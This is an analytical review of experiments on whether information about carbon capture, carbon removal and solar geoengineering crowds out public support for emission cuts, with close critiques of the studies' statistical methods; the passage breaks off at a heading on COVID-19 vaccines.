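Carbon capture gives people a more direct reason to relax than carbon removal does, because it would let a coal plant keep running with much lower emissions. It also has powerful backers in the fossil fuel industry. But experimenters have rarely tested whether hearing about it lowers support for renewable energy, a fossil fuel phase-out or a carbon price.

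The closest test is by Marlow and Makovi (2023), in *Non-transformative climate policy options decrease conservative support for renewable energy*. They asked whether the presence of a carbon capture policy reduces support for a renewable energy policy among Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative. Daily Kos, a progressive campaigning site that is unsympathetic to carbon capture, gives some of the details in *Carbon Capture Policy Option Reduces Conservative Support Renewables Study Finds*. In a sample of 2,374 people, the researchers compared support for the renewable policy when it appeared alone with support when it appeared next to the capture policy, which they had adapted from an ExxonMobil press release. Conservatives supported renewable energy less when they saw both policies, and liberals were unaffected.

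This is a kind of crowding out, but it needn't involve a false sense of security. Conservatives who saw both options also thought that fewer Republicans would support the renewable policy, though nobody had told them which party favoured which option. Liberals and conservatives alike underestimated how many Republicans supported renewable energy. Perhaps the capture policy sounded friendlier to the oil industry, which made the renewable policy look like the Democrats' choice and put conservatives off it. If so, a capture policy could reduce support for wind farms even among people who remained just as worried about the climate, and questions about perceived threat wouldn't detect the effect.

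Participants also saw two policies side by side, so a conservative who prefers capture to wind power hasn't necessarily become less willing to cut emissions. Capture cuts emissions too if it works, and she has moved her support from one precaution to another. The danger is that the one she now prefers will arrive late or perform badly. Marlow and Makovi raise this risk, citing research that puts some current capture projects at under 50 per cent effectiveness.

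In Antoan and colleagues' study of solar geoengineering, a balanced text seemed, if anything, to raise support for climate policy among people less concerned about warming. This is another reason not to assume that conservatives are generally prone to crowding out. Marlow and Makovi used an oil company's wording and offered a rival policy, and either could explain why their results differed.

*Carbon Capture and Storage in the United States* (2021) used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge policies whose features the researchers vary at random. A ban on building new coal and gas plants without capture was more popular than either subsidies for capture or higher taxes on fossil power generated without it. This suggests that capture can be part of a strict rule that people like, and doesn't have to be an excuse for having no rule. But every option involved capture, so we can't tell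 from the experiment how popular a ban on new fossil plants would have been without any mention of it.

Ferguson, Witt and colleagues (2019) varied the questions that 594 people in Australia answered before rating a range of energy technologies (*Effects of message framing on the support for carbon capture and storage*). People who first answered questions testing their knowledge of energy supported coal, gas and nuclear power more and renewables less. Those who first answered questions about their own habits, such as saving water or recycling, became more favourable to nearly all the technologies, with significant increases for carbon capture, gas, nuclear power and biomass.

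So support for capture doesn't have to come at the expense of other energy sources. But everyone in the survey read a definition of carbon capture before rating anything, so there was no comparison group that hadn't been told about it. The experiment is more useful as a warning about measurement. If a few questions about recycling can shift people's ratings of gas and nuclear power, a small shift after a text about capture may have little to do with the promise of a fix.

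In *Informed and Uninformed Opinions on New Measures to Address Climate Change* (2014), the German researchers Kniebes, Merk and colleagues examined how extra information changes people's acceptance of storing captured carbon dioxide under the seabed, planting trees and solar geoengineering. Their results can't show whether people who come to accept seabed storage become less willing to close coal plants.

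### Attitudes to removal are a different outcome

Much of the research on carbon removal also focuses on whether people like the technology. Sloot, for instance, examined how different descriptions of direct air capture's role affect support for it. The largest recent review of such work is *Perceptions and communication* (Bellamy, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a chapter in the third edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*. It covers 75 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025 and identifies 14 factors that might drive public attitudes to removal. The evidence was strong for several, including cost, effects on ecosystems and trust in the people involved.

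The review reports mixed evidence on "mitigation deterrence or moral hazard", which it defines as the risk that removal delays emission cuts. The second edition of The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal had reached much the same conclusion. The review concerns attitudes to removal, specifically whether people who see a risk of delay are less favourable to the technology. Its finding therefore doesn't mean that researchers disagree about whether news of removal makes people less willing to cut emissions.

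Fear of moral hazard can shape people's attitudes to carbon removal whether or not hearing about removal crowds out their support for other climate policies. Suppose an environmentalist reads about direct air capture and suspects that oil companies will use it as an excuse for delay. She may oppose the technology for that reason and support a carbon tax more strongly than before. She would count as evidence that fear of moral hazard drives attitudes to removal, and as evidence against crowding out. Her neighbour might have no such suspicion, welcome the technology and lose interest in the tax. He would fit the same pattern in attitudes to removal, since he sees no risk of delay and likes the technology, but he would be an example of crowding out.

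Some of the review's other findings do bear on crowding out. The public is still largely unfamiliar with removal, and Bellamy and colleagues warn that the opinions people give in surveys may therefore change easily. They also found that most newspaper articles on removal emphasise the need to reduce emissions and don't present removal as an alternative. Most of this coverage is therefore closer to the balanced texts in the experiments than to ExxonMobil's press release. But newspaper coverage of removal has fallen by 24 per cent a year since 2021.

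## When does news of a fix raise support for precaution?

The clearest cases come from solar geoengineering. In one experiment, Germans who read about it spent a little more on cutting emissions, and in another, Americans who read about it were a little more willing to vote for a carbon tax. But neither average rise is statistically significant until the researchers adjust for other survey answers, and such adjustments can make an effect appear where there is none. A frightening fix may well make some people support precaution more, but the evidence that it does so on average is weak.

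### Carbon offsets in Germany

In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015) gave members of a German online panel €10 each. They could spend any of it on carbon offset certificates, which pay for projects such as wind farms, and keep the rest. Each €1 certificate covered 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide, about what a car emits between Hamburg and Berlin.

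Everyone first read about the causes of climate change, emission cuts and ways of adapting. The researchers analysed 658 people in three randomly assigned groups:

- The basic group (243 people) read nothing more.
- The geoengineering group (211) also read about spraying particles into the upper atmosphere.
- The long-text group (204) read instead about future heatwaves, droughts and rising seas, in a text as long as the one on geoengineering.

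The geoengineering text explained that the particles could slow warming much faster than emission cuts. It also warned that they could harm ecosystems, the ozone layer and human health, and that their use could cause political conflict. Its heading, "Manipulation of global surface temperature", would reassure few readers.

The basic group bought 4.00 offsets on average, the long-text group 4.22 and the geoengineering group 4.59. None of these differences was statistically significant. After adjusting for people's attitudes and background, Merk and colleagues estimated that reading about geoengineering raised purchases by 0.77 offsets compared with the basic group (p = 0.011). That is about 39 kilograms of carbon dioxide, or slightly more than the average German emits in a day.

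The long-text group is the better comparison, because its members did the same amount of reading. The unadjusted gap with that group is 0.37 offsets, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. The adjusted gap is 0.74, twice as large. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the adjusted one comes from a statistical model that accounts for purchases clustering at zero and ten. Still, adjustment shouldn't change the result of a randomised experiment this much, so the choice of what to adjust for matters here.

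### A carbon tax in the United States

In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) asked 1,571 American adults how they would vote on a national carbon tax that would start at $15 per ton of carbon dioxide and cost the average person $10 a month. The researchers modelled the tax on a specific 2018 Washington state ballot proposal because people tend to favour climate policy in general more than any particular policy. About half the participants first read an illustrated summary of solar geoengineering, and the others went straight to the tax question.

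Cherry and colleagues also measured participants' cultural outlook with eight statements. Hierarchical people favour clear social ranks and roles, and egalitarians don't. Individualists think people should look after themselves, whereas communitarians emphasise the group more. Each participant belongs to one category from each pair, so the last four rows of the table overlap.

| Support for the carbon tax | Read nothing extra | Read about geoengineering |
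|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 65.5% | 68.7% |
| Egalitarian | 79.8% | 86.1% |
| Communitarian | 79.4% | 85.6% |
| Hierarchical | 45.6% | 45.7% |
| Individualist | 47.0% | 46.7% |

The overall rise of 3.2 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.172). The group sizes imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 8. Adjustment raised the estimate only slightly, to 3.5 points, but made it more precise, and the rise became statistically significant (p = 0.040).

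The result for egalitarians is more convincing. Their support rose by 6.3 points before adjustment, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in eighty. After adjustment, support rose by 6.9 points among egalitarians and 6.1 among communitarians, but these findings are not independent because many people are in both groups.

The experiment had no comparison text to match the one about geoengineering, and Cherry and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of what that text said from the effect of reading more. The vote was also hypothetical, so voting yes cost participants nothing.

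### How adjustment can create a false effect

Researchers can safely adjust for age, which a text about geoengineering can't affect, but adjusting for answers that people give after reading the text is riskier, because the text may have influenced those answers.

Suppose a text has no effect on how many offsets people buy. Each group has 100 people. Half are keen and buy six offsets whatever they read, and half are reluctant and buy two, so both groups average four. In the comparison group, the keen people say they feel morally obliged to cut emissions and the reluctant people say they don't. In the geoengineering group, the text persuades 25 of the 50 keen people that they are no longer obliged, but those 25 still buy six offsets.

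A researcher who adjusts for moral obligation compares people who gave the same answer. Those who feel obliged buy six offsets in both groups. Those who don't feel obliged buy two in the comparison group, where all of them are reluctant. In the geoengineering group they are a mixture of 50 reluctant people and 25 keen ones, and their average is:

(50 × 2 + 25 × 6) ÷ 75 = 3.3 offsets

The text now seems to have raised purchases, although it didn't change what anyone bought. If it had instead made some reluctant people feel obliged, the same adjustment would have made purchases seem to fall when they had not.

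Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that this kind of bias can go in either direction and be of any size. They also reviewed 75 articles reporting experiments in three leading political science journals and found that 35 had made the mistake of adjusting for, or selecting people by, something the treatment could have changed.

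Merk and colleagues adjusted for moral obligation, among other attitudes. They also adjusted for how the purchase arrangements had influenced people's decisions, which they could ask about only after the purchase. Someone who has just bought eight offsets has a reason to speak well of the arrangements, so the purchase may have affected the answers used to explain it.

The exclusions raise a similar problem. Of the 1,262 people who completed the German experiment, the researchers dropped 375 for finishing in under 12 minutes, 210 for answering "don't know" to an important question and 19 for giving identical answers to whole blocks of questions. Merk (2016), the journal version, defends the time limit by arguing that the fast participants hadn't read carefully. That may be true, but the groups had texts of different lengths. A quick reader could be dropped from the basic group for finishing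 too fast but kept in the geoengineering group because its text took longer to read, so the people remaining in the two groups may no longer be alike. This is another reason to prefer the comparison with the long-text group.

Cherry and colleagues adjusted for whether people thought the tax would reduce emissions or hurt their local economy, opinions they asked about after the vote. The criticism matters less here because the estimate was almost the same without the adjustment. They did not adjust for these opinions when they analysed how high a priority people gave to cutting emissions, and they still found a rise, though a less certain one (p = 0.060).

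They also measured cultural outlook after people had read about geoengineering. If the text changed some answers, it could have moved people from one row of the table to another, though a few paragraphs probably don't change anyone's view of social rank very much. Asking such questions first can change how people react to the treatment, as Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. For example, a reader who has just called herself an egalitarian may answer the next question as she thinks an egalitarian should.

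Neither research team seems to have published a reply to this criticism or a reanalysis that adjusts only for characteristics the text couldn't have changed. Until someone does that reanalysis, the unadjusted averages are the safer guide. They show little sign that support falls, but they don't establish that it rises.

### Do sceptics become less dismissive?

Cherry and colleagues found no change among hierarchical people and individualists, who tend to be more sceptical about climate risks. The Cultural Cognition Project's earlier experiment tested whether news of geoengineering makes such people more receptive to climate science, since geoengineering offers a response to warming that doesn't restrict business.

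Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues described the experiment in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* and published it as *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015). Participants read one of three invented news stories. In one, scientists called for stricter limits on carbon dioxide. In another, they called for more investment in geoengineering. The control story was about paying for traffic lights. Everyone then judged an article reporting that carbon dioxide stays in the air longer than scientists had thought.

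Hierarchical individualists found the article more credible after the geoengineering story than after the story about stricter limits, by 0.17 points on a standardised scale (p = 0.03). Egalitarian communitarians found it less credible, by 0.20 points (p = 0.01). The gap between the two groups therefore shrank partly because people who usually accept climate science became more doubtful.

Readers of the geoengineering story were less divided only in comparison with readers of the story about stricter limits. The gap was about as wide among readers of the traffic-light story. Kahan and colleagues reply that real life has no control condition, because people hear about climate science while arguing over what to do. That defence is reasonable, but it makes the result depend heavily on the story about stricter limits. Skeptical Science noticed that this story called for carbon dioxide levels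 of 175 parts per million, apparently a misprint, which would be low enough for an ice age, so some sceptics may have been reacting to an absurd demand.

Average concern about climate change was slightly higher (0.13 points, p < 0.01) after the geoengineering story than after the one about traffic lights. But the gap in concern between the two camps didn't change significantly, and Kahan and colleagues didn't ask whether people would pay for emission cuts. Raimi and colleagues later looked for the effect in the United States and found that reading about geoengineering did not make conservatives less sceptical that humans are changing the climate.

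### Alarm, avoidance or reactance?

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the term "reactance" for the motivation to recover a freedom that someone seems to be threatening or taking away, in this case the freedom to keep one's own view. A rise in support for precaution counts as reactance only if it comes from this motivation. To identify it, researchers usually look for signs such as anger at the message and arguments against it.

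News of geoengineering can also raise support for precaution because readers are alarmed that experts would even consider it, or because they want to make it unnecessary. Neither reaction requires readers to feel that someone is pressuring them.

In Merk and colleagues' study, 42 per cent of people said they found climate change more threatening after reading about geoengineering, and only 3 per cent found it less so. Those who found it more threatening bought an estimated 0.67 more offsets than the comparison groups, but those whose alarm hadn't changed bought an estimated 0.81 more. Increased alarm therefore doesn't seem to explain the extra purchases.

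The researchers concluded that people bought offsets to make geoengineering less likely. To test this, they asked the geoengineering group whether scientists should study the particles in laboratories and with computer models, without releasing any. If people were trying to avoid the technology, its opponents should have bought more offsets.

| Should scientists do this research? | Estimated extra offsets | Standard error |
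|---|---|---|
| Disagree | 1.33 | 0.76 |
| Tend to disagree | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Tend to agree | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Agree | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| Don't know | 2.00 | 0.82 |

The numbers don't follow that pattern. Opponents did buy more, but so did people who fully approved of the research, and those who didn't know what to think bought the most. Merk and colleagues answer that someone can approve of research and still hope nobody ever uses the technology. That is plausible, but it means almost any result would fit their explanation.

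The comparison is also weak because only the geoengineering group answered this question. The "don't know" row therefore compares undecided people in that group with everyone in the other two groups, and undecided people may simply be more generous.

Merk and colleagues had a better measure, because all three groups rated how well the particles would work. Purchases rose by 1.10 offsets among people who thought the particles would be largely ineffective and by 1.57 among those who couldn't judge, but did not rise among those who thought they would work. Yet people who expect the particles to work have the most reason to think that governments will use them. If avoidance were the main motive, we might expect their purchases to rise somewhat too.

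The people who thought the particles would work are also the most likely to relax about emissions. Merk and colleagues report that this group did not, but their estimate for it is a fall of 0.18 offsets with a standard error of 0.61, so the true effect could be a fall of more than one offset, about a quarter of what people normally bought.

None of the three studies reports a measure of reactance. Merk and colleagues' analysis includes no question about feeling pressured or annoyed. Cherry and colleagues did not measure alarm or fear of the technology after people read the text, and they leave the cause of the rise to future research. Kahan and colleagues measured concern about the climate, which could show alarm but not whether anyone felt pressured.

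Reactance doesn't fit the German and American results well, because the texts listed the technology's drawbacks and didn't urge anyone to stop cutting emissions. Kahan and colleagues' story was more likely to provoke it. According to Skeptical Science, the story called limits on emissions "a wasteful and futile strategy", which might well annoy someone who favours them. Egalitarian communitarians became more doubtful about the scientific evidence after reading it. This may have been resistance to the story, but there is no sign that they became more supportive of cutting emissions.

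Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups the same facts about geoengineering and telling only one of them that emission cuts are now unnecessary. If reactance causes the rise, support for cuts should rise more in that group, and its members should say they felt pressured.

### A fix that people would rather not need

In both studies where support for precaution may have risen, many people would rather not see the fix used. Spraying sulphate into the sky sounds dangerous, and the German text listed several ways it might go wrong. Players in Cherry and colleagues' later group game also invested more in mitigation when geoengineering was available and someone else could overuse it. Carbon removal is less frightening, and Hart and colleagues found no rise in support after people read about it.

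News of an unwelcome fix doesn't always raise support for precaution, though. Balanced accounts of geoengineering also made Americans more worried about having to rely on unproven technologies, but hardly changed their support for climate policies.

News of a fix may also raise support without frightening people. Kahan and colleagues' story presented geoengineering as cheap and certain to work, and concern about the climate still rose a little. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found that reading about reforestation, which frightens hardly anyone, directly raised conservatives' support for cutting emissions. A fix that people like might therefore win over some sceptics by making climate policy seem less hostile to their values. But Raimi and colleagues did not find less scepticism among conservatives, which makes this explanation doubtful, at least for solar geoengineering.

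Fear of the fix raises support for precaution only if people also believe that precaution now would make the fix less necessary. The German text gave them a reason to believe this by explaining that the spraying would have to continue until greenhouse gas levels fell. Someone who thinks governments will spray the stratosphere whatever happens to emissions may dislike spraying just as much, but has no reason to pay a carbon tax to prevent it.

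## Does it matter how the fix is described and who describes it?

The description matters, at least when it is extreme. Americans who read that solar geoengineering could largely solve climate change worried less about climate change, which seems to have lowered their support for cutting emissions. The effect was smaller among those who read that geoengineering was one small part of the solution.

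Who makes the promise may matter too, but there is less evidence on this. Researchers have mostly tested whether the speaker changes people's opinion of the technology, and we can infer little from that about their support for emission cuts.

### A major solution, a partial solution or a disaster

In the 2019 experiment by Raimi and colleagues, Americans read differently worded descriptions of geoengineering. One presented it as a major solution and suggested we wouldn't have to do much more about climate change. Another presented it as a partial solution, a small piece of a big puzzle, and a third as a disaster.

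Both extreme versions lowered support for emission cuts. The major-solution text made people less worried about climate change, while the disaster text made geoengineering seem riskier. Lower worry and higher perceived risk were each associated with lower support.

The second result is surprising, because people who fear a technology should have a reason to make it unnecessary. Perhaps a story about engineers wrecking the planet makes readers suspicious of ambitious climate policy in general, or convinces them that the climate is beyond help.

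Raimi and colleagues describe both falls as indirect effects that occurred through a change in another attitude. So, as in the carbon removal study, there is stronger evidence that the major-solution text reduced worry than that this reduced worry lowered support.

Both conservatives and others reacted this way, though Cherry and colleagues note that conservatives and moderates were less affected than liberals. That may be because many conservatives supported the cuts only weakly to begin with.

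It is less clear whether the partial-solution text also lowered support. Antoan and colleagues write that it did not. Raimi and colleagues call it "less susceptible" to moral hazard, which allows for a small fall. Both statements can be true, because a small fall may not be statistically significant.

For the same reason, a significant fall after one text and no significant fall after another don't show that the texts had different effects. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the major-solution text lowered support by 0.15 points and the partial-solution text by 0.08, each with a standard error of 0.07. Only the first fall would be significant, but the 0.07-point difference between them could easily be chance. The better reason to trust hedged descriptions is that balanced accounts of solar geoengineering hardly changed average support in the experiments by Antoan and colleagues and by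 Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo.

The major-solution text also claimed both that the technology would work well and that little else would be needed. Kahan and colleagues' invented news story made the first claim just as strongly, and average concern about the climate rose slightly. An optimistic description may therefore do harm mainly when it suggests that people can stop doing other things. Nobody seems to have tested the two claims separately. That would require one more group of readers, who are told that the technology will work very well and that emissions must fall anyway.

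### Adverts on Facebook

Merk and Wagner tested descriptions on people scrolling through Facebook. They paid for adverts from a large American environmental organisation and counted how many people responded. Nobody saw more than one version.

The first experiment ran for four days in June 2018. It reached 171,607 users, who could "like" the organisation's page. Each advert about solar geoengineering had a matching advert about ordinary climate action:

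- The "rational" and "sensible" adverts asked whether solar geoengineering could help address climate change, and invited people to promote rational or sensible policy. The matching adverts asked the same about clean technology.
- The "techno-fix" advert asked whether solar geoengineering was a techno-fix for stabilising temperatures. The matching advert asked about "smart technology".
- The "Big Oil" advert called solar geoengineering "Big Oil's latest excuse against climate action" and asked people to help fight back. The matching advert accused Big Oil of still making excuses and didn't mention geoengineering.

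Merk and Wagner interpret likes in opposite ways depending on the advert. If the "sensible" geoengineering advert got more likes than its match, they would count this as crowding out, because the technology would be attracting people more than emission cuts did. If the "Big Oil" advert got more likes than its match, they would count this as crowding in, because people would be rallying against the technology.

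The rule makes sense for the hostile adverts but is doubtful for the friendly ones. Someone who likes an environmental group's page after reading about "sensible" geoengineering may want both the technology and emissions cuts. The group is known for ambitious but traditional climate policy, so liking its page could even express support for cuts.

Merk and Wagner divided their users into four audiences, and the geoengineering adverts did not do significantly better or worse than their matches in any of them. In the largest audience, 1.51 per cent of people liked the page after the "sensible" geoengineering advert and 1.68 per cent after its match.

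### Complement or substitute?

The other two experiments, in spring 2019, compared hedged and unhedged promises more directly. In each, one advert described only the need to cut emissions, and the others described carbon removal or solar geoengineering as either a complement to those cuts or a substitute for them.

The complement adverts explained that the technology doesn't address the root cause of climate change, warned people not to be distracted by it, and asked them to support the organisation's work to reduce emissions. The substitute adverts claimed that the technology limits climate change "without needing to cut greenhouse-gas emissions" and asked people to support work to explore it.

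About 91,000 users saw an invitation to sign up for the organisation's newsletter, and about 82,000 saw an invitation to like its page. All had shown an interest in environmental topics. The table gives the percentage of liberals and of moderates who responded.

| Advert | Sign-ups, liberals | Sign-ups, moderates | Likes, liberals | Likes, moderates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emission cuts only | 2.06 | 1.34 | 2.70 | 2.55 |
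| Carbon removal as complement | 1.32 | 0.57 | 2.60 | 2.76 |
| Carbon removal as substitute | 1.17 | 0.64 | 2.13 | 2.22 |
| Solar geoengineering as complement | 0.89 | 0.86 | 3.07 | 3.56 |
| Solar geoengineering as substitute | 1.25 | 0.90 | 2.74 | 2.40 |

The newsletter results don't fit Merk and Wagner's summary that balanced messages have little effect. Among liberals, every advert that mentioned either technology cut sign-ups by more than a third. The complement advert for solar geoengineering cut them by more than half, even though it asked people to support the same work on emissions as the comparison advert did. These falls were highly statistically significant. Conservatives also signed up less, but those differences could be due to chance.

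Merk and Wagner accept that engagement with climate action was crowded out here, but this doesn't follow from their own rule that crowding out would show up as *more* responses to the substitute adverts. Those adverts got fewer sign-ups, so people weren't abandoning emission cuts for geoengineering. They may have been less interested in an unfamiliar technology, or less patient with a longer advert (four or five sentences instead of three).

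The likes support this more modest explanation. The complement advert for solar geoengineering, which did so badly with the newsletter, got more likes than the comparison advert, significantly so among moderates. If reading it had weakened people's commitment to cutting emissions, likes should have fallen too.

The likes offer some support for hedging. Moderates liked the complement version of the solar advert more often than the substitute version (3.56 against 2.40 per cent, p = 0.003), and this result survived Merk and Wagner's correction for twelve such comparisons. Liberals liked the complement version of the carbon removal advert more often (p = 0.028). With the newsletter, however, liberals preferred the substitute version of the solar advert (p = 0.025), and Merk and Wagner warn against reading much into any of these results. The two versions also asked people to support different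 work. Someone who ignored the substitute advert may have wanted the organisation to keep working on cutting emissions, which would not suggest weaker support for those cuts.

### The attack on Big Oil

The political difference was most striking for the "Big Oil" adverts in the first experiment. Among users interested in the environment, adding solar geoengineering to the attack lowered the share of liberals who liked the page by 0.74 percentage points, from 3.21 to about 2.47 per cent. It raised the share of conservatives who liked the page by 0.61 points, from 2.30 to about 2.91 per cent. By Merk and Wagner's rule, the advert crowded out support for cutting emissions among liberals and crowded it in among conservatives.

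Their simpler explanation is more convincing. The plain attack on Big Oil fired up liberals and put conservatives off. The geoengineering version was less direct, because some of its few words were about a technology most people hadn't heard of, so both groups reacted less strongly. Compared with the mild "rational" advert about clean technology, the geoengineering attack didn't significantly change either group's response.

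The number of likes is also small. About 6,700 liberals and 4,300 conservatives saw one of the two attacks. If each group was split evenly between the attacks, the liberal result comes from about 108 likes against 83, and the conservative result from about 50 against 63. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the liberals' about one time in fourteen, and a gap as large as the conservatives' about one time in five. The contrast between the two groups is harder to attribute to chance, but it is one of many contrasts that Merk and Wagner could have found.

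Wagner was more confident in Anthropocene's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024), where he said that messages can produce moral hazard or its opposite if they are extreme enough. Raimi and colleagues' results support that claim better than his own results do.

### How little a like can show

In the first experiment, 3,229 people liked the page, or 1.88 per cent of those who saw an advert. Likes don't measure how the adverts affected the other 98 per cent. An advert could make a quarter of its readers slightly less willing to pay a carbon tax without changing the number of likes, if those readers never click on adverts.

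Likes are also visible to the user's friends, which may help explain why the likes and the private newsletter sign-ups differed. Merk and Wagner treat both as signs of attention and of interest in climate policy, but people can also click out of curiosity or anger. They concede that an effect on Facebook may not extend to people's broader beliefs, and that the experiment "most directly tests behavior exhibited on Facebook".

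Another problem is that Facebook's algorithm is designed to show each advert to people who are likely to respond to it, rather than to people chosen at random. Two adverts with different wording may therefore reach different people, and any difference in likes could come from the audience instead of the text.

Suppose that 3.5 per cent of keen environmentalists like the page whatever they read, and 1 per cent of everyone else. If the algorithm shows the advert about emission cuts to an audience that is 60 per cent keen, the response will be:

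(0.6 × 3.5) + (0.4 × 1) = 2.5 per cent

If it shows the geoengineering advert to an audience that is only 40 per cent keen, the response will be:

(0.4 × 3.5) + (0.6 × 1) = 2.0 per cent

The gap of half a percentage point is about as large as several in the table above, even though the words had no effect on anyone in this example.

Merk and Wagner expected Facebook to show the geoengineering adverts mainly to people interested in "chemtrails", the conspiracy theory that aircraft secretly spray chemicals, so they excluded these people from their other audiences. They also split their largest audience into 48 groups by age, gender, politics and interest in the environment, and spent the same amount on each.

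This helped by preventing the algorithm from favouring groups such as older women. Women over 65 were 6 per cent of American Facebook users but 23 per cent of the audience when the algorithm chose the audience without this restriction. But within a group, such as liberal women aged 45 to 64 who care about the environment, the algorithm could still pick different women for different adverts. Adjusting for age and gender afterwards can't correct for that, and neither can a sample of 340,000, which reduces only chance error.

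### Is direct air capture essential, or only a back-up?

A hedge can also be a condition, such as "we will need this only if emissions don't fall fast enough". *The role of framing in public support for direct air capture* (Sloot and Bostrom, 2024) tested that condition on 2,891 Americans, who answered a short survey to get past a website's paywall.

Everyone read a brief introduction to direct air capture, which uses machines to filter carbon dioxide from the air. Participants then read that the technology was essential for stopping global warming, that the need for it depended on future emission cuts, or neither. They also read that it would remove past emissions, that it would remove future emissions, or neither, which made nine combinations in all.

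Sloot and Bostrom expected support for direct air capture to rise when people read that it was essential or would clean up past emissions, because neither description presents it as competing with emission cuts. They expected the other two descriptions to lower support by suggesting that people could pollute now and clean up later.

The results only partly matched the predictions. On a seven-point scale, the text about future emissions lowered support by about 0.35 points compared with no extra text, as predicted. But the claim that the technology was essential lowered it by almost as much (0.33 points), the opposite of the prediction. Each effect is a little under 0.2 standard deviations. The conditional description and the one about past emissions had no significant effect on their own.

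A simpler explanation may be that almost any extra text about direct air capture makes people slightly less supportive of it. People who read no extra text rated the technology 4.50 out of 7 on average, while the averages for the eight other combinations ranged from 3.98 to 4.26. The effect seems to have been strongest among people who weren't worried about climate change. Both the "essential" and the "depends on future cuts" texts lowered their support, while very worried people were unaffected.

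The experiment's best evidence on crowding out comes from a question in which Sloot and Bostrom asked people to divide a budget between two options: direct air capture, and renewable energy combined with energy efficiency. On average, people gave slightly more to renewables and efficiency, and none of the descriptions changed the split significantly. So telling people that machines could remove future emissions didn't lead them to shift money away from preventing those emissions.

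That is mildly reassuring, but a fixed budget can't show whether people want to spend less on the climate overall. Everyone in the main analysis had also read about direct air capture. Sloot and Bostrom surveyed 202 people who read neither the introduction nor any of the descriptions, but left them out of that analysis. More than half of those who began the survey didn't finish it. If some texts led more people to quit than others, the remaining groups may not be fully comparable.

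Sloot and Bostrom also asked whether direct air capture would prolong the use of fossil fuels. The descriptions did not significantly change the answers. People who agreed that it would tended to support the technology more (a correlation of 0.39). Part of this correlation may come from a habit of giving high ratings, since both questions used the same seven-star scale. The correlation was stronger, at 0.50, among people who had never heard of the technology and so had little else to base their ratings on. On the budget question, which had a different format, people who expected more fossil fuel use allocated very slightly less to direct air capture.

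### Who is speaking?

Although Merk and Wagner write about "extreme messengers", all their adverts came from the same environmental organisation. Some of the adverts portrayed Big Oil as the villain, but the experiment didn't test how people would react to a promise from an oil company.

In *Removing carbon, governing deployment*, Scott-Buechler (2026) came closer to testing whether it matters who describes the fix. She surveyed 1,488 American adults about a law to invest in carbon removal and varied who proposed it and who endorsed it. An endorsement from an environmental group raised approval of the law, and one from a fossil fuel company lowered it. Sponsorship by Republican lawmakers raised support among Republicans but lowered it overall.

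In a preprint of the study, *Removing carbon, restoring trust* (2024), Democrats' odds of supporting the law were 0.42 times as high when only Republicans sponsored it as when lawmakers from both parties did. If half of Democrats would support the law with sponsors from both parties, about 30 per cent would support it with only Republican sponsors.

The preprint reports a figure of 4.66 for Republicans, which Scott-Buechler reads as the increase in their odds of support. But in a model of this kind, 4.66 is the odds ratio for Republicans divided by the odds ratio of 0.42 for Democrats. The odds ratio for Republicans is therefore 0.42 × 4.66, or about 1.96. That would raise their support from 50 to about 66 per cent, which is a large change but much smaller than 4.66 suggests.

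The endorsements had smaller effects. Among Democrats, the fossil fuel company's endorsement multiplied the odds of a more favourable answer by 0.66 compared with a community leader's, which would lower a 50 per cent chance to about 40 per cent. The environmental group's endorsement multiplied the odds by 1.52, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 60 per cent. For Republicans, the same calculation gives multipliers of about 0.94 and 0.93, so neither endorsement seems to have mattered much to them.

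These endorsement results are self-reported. The survey asked people whether the endorsement increased or decreased their support, and people can misjudge what has influenced them. Some may also have used the question to express their opinion of oil companies.

The speaker's party may matter more than the description. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2024), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, tested messages that varied in wording and source on 2,000 American voters. Some messages presented solar geoengineering as a complement to other climate action, some as a substitute, and some as a moral hazard. Whether the source belonged to the voter's own party strongly influenced trust and support for the technology, and outweighed any effect of the wording.

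However, *Public response to solar geoengineering* (Bolsen, Palm and Luke, 2023) found that media descriptions can have a powerful and lasting effect on support for spraying particles into the stratosphere. Both findings could hold if wording matters a great deal while a technology is unfamiliar, and much less after political parties have taken sides.

All three studies measured support for the technology or for a law to fund it, so they don't show whether the speaker affects support for cutting emissions. The two kinds of support might not move together. People who distrust an oil company's promise of carbon removal may reject its plan and keep supporting a carbon tax. A promise from an environmental group might reduce support for the tax more, because people believe it. A direct test would give people the same promise from different speakers and then ask whether they support the tax.

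People in Scott-Buechler's survey generally expected a removal law to reduce fossil fuel use and increase the use of renewable energy, and they showed little awareness that politicians might use removal as an excuse for delay. According to the preprint, Democrats who were told of the fossil fuel company's endorsement were somewhat less optimistic about renewables, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071).

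This optimism could either protect support for emission cuts or weaken it. Someone who expects a removal law to bring more wind farms may see removal and renewable energy as parts of one plan and vote for both. Or she may conclude that the removal law already covers renewable energy and see no need for a separate law to pay for it.

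## What happens with fixes outside climate engineering?

People do seem to favor less precaution when a fix is close and credible. In a Swedish experiment in December 2020, people who had just read about the coming COVID-19 vaccines said they would be less careful than people who hadn't. Americans became less willing to back a carbon tax when they could also choose a painless policy, and voters wanted less regulation of companies that had begun to restrain themselves. These effects are clearer than those of balanced descriptions of solar geoengineering, which hardly changed average support for emission cuts.

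But only the vaccine was fully a promised fix. The painless policy and the companies' own measures are closer to weak precautions that compete with stronger ones. Someone may prefer them because they demand less, without counting on a technology that doesn't exist yet.

### A vaccine only weeks away

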